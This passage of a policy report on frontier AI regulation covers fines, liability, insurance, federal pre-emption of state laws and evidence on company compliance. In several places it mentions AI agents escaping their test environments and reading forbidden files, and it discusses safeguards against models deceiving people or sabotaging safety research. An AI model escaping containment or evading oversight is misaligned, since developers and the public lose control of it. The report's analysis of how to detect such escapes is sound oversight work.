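A more basic limit on penalties imposed after a disaster is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the hypothetical company is worth $100 billion, and that each year its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would prevent far more expected harm than it cost, but paying for it would leave the company $40 million a year worse off on average.

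Raising the fine for causing an epidemic would have no effect, because the company would already be bankrupt, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect a fine or damages. A fine might even leave the victims of an epidemic with less, if the state competed with them for the company's remaining assets.

Four other tools can help, though each works for a different range of harms.

**Liability for damages** rises with the harm, unlike a fixed fine. It suits an accident that costs $2 billion, since the company can pay and the victims have a reason to sue. They still have to prove that the model caused the harm and, under ordinary negligence law, that the company was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts also award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the company pays for part of the catastrophic risk while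 it still has the money. Courts would have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe, which is about as difficult as the risk assessments.

**Compulsory insurance** would put more money at stake and give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies. An insurer that stood to lose $20 billion would want to see the company's monitoring system, and could charge more or refuse cover if there was none. If the law required cover before release, a refusal would block the release, as a denied licence would. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and federal law limits the operators' liability to roughly that sum. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting prices.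 In the example, $20 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake from 1% of the epidemic's cost to 1.2%.

**Personal liability** penalises executives directly, which matters because they can keep their past salaries when a company fails. British regulators, for example, can fine a bank's responsible senior manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. FRONTIER's prison term for wilfully defying an emergency order also applies to individuals. Such penalties suit deliberate acts, such as lying to an official, but are a poor way to punish bad judgements about uncertain risks, because executives might respond by avoiding written warnings. A remote chance of prison after a catastrophe would probably do little to deter someone who didn't expect to survive it or to be living in a functioning country afterwards.

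Duties imposed in advance allow the government to penalize a company before anyone is hurt, while the company can still pay. If the law required a $50 million safeguard, the fine for omitting it was $1.2 billion, and the chance of detection was 20%, the expected penalty would be $240 million. That is more than the safeguard's price, so the company would buy it. If the fine were only $1 million, the company would save money by omitting the safeguard. Advance duties therefore solve the problem of companies being unable to pay for a catastrophe only if fines are large and someone checks compliance, and only for safeguards that legislators or officials have thought to require.

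These tools can also reinforce each other. A court can treat a company's breach of a safety duty as evidence of negligence, and an insurer can use an auditor's report to set premiums. Fines seem most necessary for the largest harms, which exceed what a company can pay in damages and what its insurance covers.

### Enforcement so far

The most important American case, California's November suit against OpenAI over its escaped agents, relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law rather than a frontier AI law. California used these older laws because it had already concluded that SB 53, its frontier AI law, did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. The older laws may also be more expensive for a defendant. California's Unfair Competition Law, the usual basis for such consumer suits, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each affected customer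 as a separate violation. A misleading statement to a million customers could in theory cost $2.5 billion, although judges usually award far less.

The case will test how far general laws reach, but a nuisance claim requires some interference with the public. It would be hard to use one to punish a company for lacking a framework or testing poorly if nothing had yet gone wrong. SB 53 covers those breaches, but its penalties are too small to worry a company of OpenAI's size.

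According to ZwillGen, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report from 1 January 2027. Its figures on employees' disclosures will give outsiders some idea of how many possible violations reach his office.

The European Commission's new powers began in August 2026, and it used them that month to send information requests. These requests let it compare what a company does with what the Code requires. A request does not mean that officials suspect a breach, but the answers can become evidence in a later case.

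The federal government has so far acted more against state AI laws than against AI companies that might break them. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lose access to certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these moves and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

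EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that an executive order cannot block state laws on its own. He is right on the basic point, because *pre-emption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a valid federal law, and an order to government lawyers is not one. The task force can still argue in court that a state law burdens trade between the states too heavily, though this became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule on pork that mostly affected farms outside the state. But a lawsuit can succeed without a judgment if the state gives in, as Colorado partly did.

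### What FRONTIER would take from the states

Section 9 of FRONTIER would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The ban has no end date. The sponsors aimed it at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. California's suit against OpenAI would therefore probably survive. But if the state won, OpenAI might argue that a court order to report future incidents was a new obligation in a forbidden area, because the ban covers any "order, or other requirement".

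The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean any obligation that federal law does not already impose, or only those that states create after FRONTIER passes. SB 53 would remain in force under the second reading. The sponsors' summary supports the first, as does the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming a cutoff date.

The ban is also narrower in one respect than the public argument suggests, because its three areas all concern information (what a company discloses, what auditors examine and what the company reports). A state law that limited how dangerous a model may be, or made developers pay for harm regardless of fault, does not clearly fall within any of them. A state might therefore still be able to forbid a model's release even if it could no longer require the developer to disclose the model's risks. A developer would argue that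 such a law obstructs the federal scheme, and courts sometimes strike down state laws on that ground even when Congress has not expressly displaced them.

In another respect, the ban goes further than FRONTIER's own duties, because it protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, not just frontier developers. Its clause on incident reports covers incidents involving any "AI model", so a state could not require a small developer to report the theft of a cheap but dangerous biological model, even though FRONTIER would not require a report either. Congress could prevent this gap by limiting the ban to companies that have the matching federal duty.

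### A ceiling or a floor

As introduced, section 9 sets a *ceiling*, so states may not go beyond the federal duties in the three areas. Trahan's outline of 19 November would make it a *floor*, so the federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more.

The table applies both versions to existing state rules, on the assumption that "new" includes rules already in force.

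| State rule | Matching rule in FRONTIER | Under the ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 15 days to report most incidents | 72 hours | Gives way | Gives way |
| SB 53: ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever made | Ban covers transparency reports only | Probably gives way | Stands |
| SB 315: audit covers more duties, but auditor has weaker access | Narrower audit with better access | Gives way | Disputed |
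| SB 53: protection of employees from retaliation | None | Stands, because it is outside the three areas | Stands |
| General consumer protection law | None | Stands | Stands |

The Illinois audit shows why a federal floor is difficult to apply, because it protects people more than the federal rule in one way and less in another. Someone must decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. Comparing whole laws might let one weak clause invalidate an otherwise strict statute. Comparing provisions would be fairer, and Congress could let a company satisfy both governments with one audit that met the stricter rule on each point. Trahan's published outline would still need statutory wording on who makes the comparison. Leaving it to courts would mean years of uncertainty, while a federal agency hostile to state laws might find very few of them more protective.

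Trahan would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Politico's account of the rewrite, which Lau and colleagues summarise. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept pre-emption in exchange for federal safety rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A floor gives his side much less of what it wanted than that bargain would have.

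### Utah's HB 286

Republicans are on both sides of the dispute between the states and the federal government. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former sales manager at Google, proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue were nearly the same as SB 53's, and it would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could be expected to use, and allowed whistleblowers to sue.

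On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it never became law. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that it died in the Senate, while *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it. He beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back next year.

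HB 286 was about as light as SB 53, so the letter suggests that the administration objects to state duties on developers even when they are light. The following month, the White House argued in a legislative framework that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would not preempt general child protection laws. FRONTIER's ceiling makes the same exception, so it would permit HB 286's child protection plan but not its safety plan or incident reports.

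### One national rule

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a model trained in one state and sold in fifty is a national product. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith describes that states may define AI products differently or even impose contradictory duties, as some have done on online age checks. Small firms might then leave states where compliance is too hard. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of FRONTIER, said a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave America behind China (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

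CCIA's chief economist estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that Broadband Breakfast notes depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also of little use for judging frontier safety laws. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and hardly any of them concern catastrophic risk. Those few laws have similar wording and put most of their duties on a handful of companies that can afford lawyers.

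A better argument for a national rule is that the strictest large state in effect makes policy for everybody, because a developer can't easily sell one model in California and a safer one in Nevada. Voters in the other states have no say in that policy. The federal government also has classified information on weapons and foreign hackers, and can negotiate with other countries. Fiefia himself thinks it should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which would include much of what his own bill covers, and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

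The Institute for Law & AI argues that without some kind of federal law, the administration will restrict models under older powers that Congress did not design for AI, and the affected company may get no fair hearing. This is a reason for Congress to set federal duties and procedures, which it could do without forbidding stricter state rules.

### State experiments

Opponents of pre-emption reply that states have acted while Congress has not. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the temporary freeze in the June draft. FRONTIER's ban would be permanent. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that companies would use it in court against other state measures. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the draft would replace the minimum protection states now provide with a federal maximum.

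The short history of these laws supports the case for letting states experiment. FRONTIER uses New York's reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, and an audit mandate much like Illinois's. The Hugging Face breach then showed that California's injury requirement was a mistake, which other governments could avoid copying. If Congress had enacted SB 53's wording as a national ceiling in 2025, the whole country would now have that gap, and no state could close it.

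States that try different rules can mostly compare simple things, such as how many incidents companies report and what the reports cost. They learn less about preventing catastrophe. If neither California nor Texas has an epidemic, nobody learns which state's rules would have prevented one.

Butler suggests that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. If the federal law were strong enough, few states would need to go further, and courts could settle direct conflicts case by case. This seems the most sensible approach to risks that are still poorly understood, because a federal floor that states can exceed protects against a weak federal law and costs companies little when the federal law is good. Congress could limit the duplication that worries Schruers by requiring states to accept a federal report that meets state requirements. SB 53 already lets California accept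 federal incident reports in this way.

### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections changed the odds of Congress overriding stricter state laws. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Lieu, who will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat, would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling (Broadband Breakfast). He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set a federal floor. He also wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

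FRONTIER has not advanced since July. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte still hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan's rewrite has still not appeared as bill text.

A federal floor could pass the new House without Republican votes. In the Senate, it would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, including as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes. An override may not be hopeless, given that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But Republicans would find it harder to override a president of their own party on a safety law than to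 vote against a broad ban.

None of the three panellists at the December event expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, though Schruers thought there would be some movement. States may act sooner. Democrats won six more governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those five attorneys general can bring consumer protection suits like California's as soon as they take office, even if their legislatures pass no frontier law.

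## Evidence on compliance, cost and effect

Supporters of these laws expect companies to publish the required documents, to behave more carefully as a result, and so to make a catastrophe less likely. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, and most of the research so far concerns these documents. Showing that a company changed its conduct usually requires access to its records and some idea of what it would have done otherwise. A fall in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

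### What companies have published

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, and six others that had promised one did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

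The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but companies could do much better by copying one another. A framework that, for each criterion, used the best passage from the twelve companies' frameworks would score 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure written promises, so a company that breaks detailed promises can score higher than a careful company with a short document. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Some of their criteria resemble provisions of the EU Code of Practice, but a low score does not mean that a company has broken the Code, because they leave a direct comparison to later work.

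Companies also revise their frameworks, and they do not always explain what they changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies, counting a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold or how binding a promise was. Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, the account left out what had changed, the direction of the change, or both. For 30%, it did not mention even the general subject.

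One Google DeepMind threshold, for instance, concerned models that speed up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The table shows some of the revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Commitments added | Changes not fully identified by the company |
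|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | No account published |

Zhu reports that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When the 173 new commitments are also counted, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

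Language models did much of the coding, and no person independent of the author checked it. When two other models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had fully identified a change, though their overall percentages were similar. The study also covers only the text, and a company may delete a promise but keep the practice.

Zhu proposes that laws require companies to list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it makes them stricter or weaker. This would cost little, because the staff who revise a framework already have both versions. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, but not of the largest.

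### Whether companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises that 16 AI companies had made to the Biden administration into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

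The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. A company that disclosed nothing also scored zero, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a zero does not prove that a company's security was bad. High scores can also mislead. Several companies passed the indicators on watermarking pictures and sound because none of their models produced either.

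This study comes closer than the framework scores to measuring what companies do, but it does not compare their actions with what they would have done anyway. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly arranged to share non-public information with government, which has less obvious commercial value.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and includes safety research and current harms as well as frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for existential risk.

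| Company | Framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not a signatory | F |

Microsoft's scores of 18% and 73% are compatible because the first is for a demanding kind of document and the second is for fairly vague promises. A legislator could make the company look careless or responsible by citing only one score.

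The index's grades also depend on who assigns them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

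Outside checks on companies' conduct are rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to the lack of standardised external audits and calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm their claims.

### The first year of SB 53

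The largest American developers had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the law did little to bring these documents about, though it probably influenced some of their contents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and promised, in words close to the statute's, to justify any material update within 30 days. By July the framework's changelog described four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders could not check the changelog against them.

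xAI is a more doubtful case. As the table of revisions shows, it made 44 material changes to its framework by June 2026, and Zhu found no account of them, although SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may use another document as its legal framework. The attorney general could settle the question by asking xAI which document it relies on.

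Companies also did not explain their changes better once the law applied. Zhu found that, in their accounts, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in three revisions before 2026 and 67% in five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and the law may not cover Naver, the South Korean company that made one of the later five.

The main complaint that a release broke a company's own framework came within six weeks. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classified its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI lacked them.

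OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

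SB 53 helped by giving outsiders a binding text to compare with a release, but the public documents could not settle the dispute. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked how OpenAI's staff understood the sentence before the model was ready. If they had always read it as OpenAI now does, the complaint would be much weaker.

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index show no general improvement either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. The grades cover far more than SB 53 does, so they are only weak evidence about the law's effect.

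### What compliance costs

Many of the available cost estimates measure something other than what rules against catastrophic risk would cost AI companies. The trade group CCIA's figure for federal savings covers state AI laws in general, and the estimate for California's register of auditors covers only the state's own costs. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. It covered uses such as hiring software, and legislators had not yet added the duties on general-purpose models.

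If a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for SB 53's upper tier, employed ten people on its framework and reports at $400,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue. A company with $40 billion in revenue could employ fifty such people for 0.05% of revenue. On these rough assumptions, staff costs take a larger share of revenue at smaller developers, but the share is modest even for them.

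Delaying a release could cost much more. In the earlier example, the company that skipped 60 days of testing made $120 million in profit by releasing its model early, six times the yearly cost of those fifty staff. SB 53 seldom imposes that cost, because it lets companies decide how long to test.

CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while stricter bills failed. Such a law costs the leading companies little because it requires little new of them, and for the same reason it can do little to change their conduct. Fortune reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI later asked for a stricter law, so by then it evidently found SB 53 tolerable.

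### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The American aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting system for such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the body that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and circulates warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

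A partnership between the US government and the aviation industry calculated that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% in the decade to 2008. Reporting is one likely cause, but airlines also installed devices that warn of approaching ground or other aircraft, and they improved training and engines. Aviation offers good evidence that reporting changes conduct and some evidence that it reduces deaths, though the size of the reduction is unknown.

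The lesson about near misses applies to AI because developers use similar software to contain their agents, so an escape at one company can expose a weakness at another. Aviation's confidential system is designed to collect near misses, but SB 53's injury requirement excludes most of those in AI. AI companies might also be more candid if they were protected from penalties and reported to a body other than the regulator. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

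Crashes showed aviation investigators which near misses mattered, but nobody knows whether an AI agent reading a forbidden file is a step towards catastrophe or merely a nuisance. Most airliners also behave the same way from year to year, while a new AI model may fail in ways no earlier model could.

### Internal controls after Enron

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the managers of listed American companies to assess their *internal controls*, the procedures that keep accounts accurate. Larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls, a requirement similar to the compliance audits in Illinois' SB 315 and FRONTIER.

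In the first year, about one in six of the larger companies disclosed serious weaknesses, and the share fell considerably over the next few years. Companies evidently changed their controls as well as their paperwork, though some may have become better at satisfying auditors. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that companies exempt from the auditor's opinion corrected their published accounts more often than those that needed one. The exempt companies were smaller and may have had weaker accounting anyway, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

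The checks also missed many weaknesses in companies' controls. The accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had corrected accounting errors caused by such weaknesses. Only about a third had disclosed those weaknesses while their accounts were wrong.

Early cost forecasts were much too low for large companies. The securities regulator had expected an average of about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. A survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million, including a $1.3 million auditor's fee. The surveyed companies were mostly large, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The gap is still a reason for legislators to be cautious about cost estimates for AI audits that nobody has yet carried out.

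Researchers can count how many companies had to correct their accounts, but they have no comparable measure of failed AI safeguards. Good controls also do not stop a company from taking excessive risks. Lehman Brothers had passed its required audits before it collapsed in 2008, and an AI developer could likewise pass a compliance audit while taking excessive risks.

### Measuring progress without a catastrophe

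Several years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that AI laws work. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% without a law, and that the law either halves it or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the law does nothing and 95% if it works. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only about 51% confident that the law works after ten years without a catastrophe.

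Officials can measure events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as AI agents escaping their test environments. Raw counts are misleading because a company that monitors better finds more escapes. One remedy is to stage imitation escapes and see how many the company notices.

Suppose a company detects 20 of 50 imitation escapes (40%) in one year and reports 80 real ones. The total number of real escapes is then probably around 200. The next year it detects 40 of 50 imitations (80%) and reports 100 real escapes, which suggests a total of about 125. Reported escapes have risen by a quarter, while estimated total escapes have fallen by more than a third. These estimates hold only if the imitations are about as easy to notice as real escapes. They would show that the company's conduct had improved, but officials would still have to guess how much the improvement reduced the risk of catastrophe.

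### Paperwork or useful evidence

Some critics think the present laws mostly produce paperwork. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". The analysis scores the statute rather than the companies, so it cannot show that they behave badly. But its criticism of the statute is fair, because SB 53 largely lets companies set their own standards.

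The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) doubts that even a stricter law could do much about the worldwide danger. In *Regulating AI Development*, he argues that domestic rules can make local companies more transparent but cannot restrain development elsewhere, because researchers publish their methods, anyone can copy model weights, and inspectors cannot easily distinguish AI training from other computing. He also thinks the benefits of AI, such as better medical diagnosis, will make restrictions politically unsustainable.

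He overstates how easy AI development is when he writes that a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so rules that bind companies in a few countries can cover much of the frontier for now. His argument is stronger for capabilities that are a few years old, which cheaper models can often reproduce. Even so, a law that delayed the spread of a dangerous capability by two years would give hospitals and power companies time to prepare.

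Others object that the duties burden innovation. Writing and filing reports seems to cost too little to slow a leading developer much, so the objection applies mainly to licensing and mandatory testing periods.

Defenders answer that the paperwork is useful because later rules depend on it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information legislators can use to write better ones. On this view, a modest law can be worthwhile even if it does little to reduce risk at first, because it may reveal which stricter duties are necessary.

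The record so far partly supports them. Published frameworks made the studies by Zhu and by Stelling and colleagues possible, and both found specific faults that legislators can fix. SB 53's incident-reporting duty has contributed less, because officials learned of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's other escaped agents in other ways.
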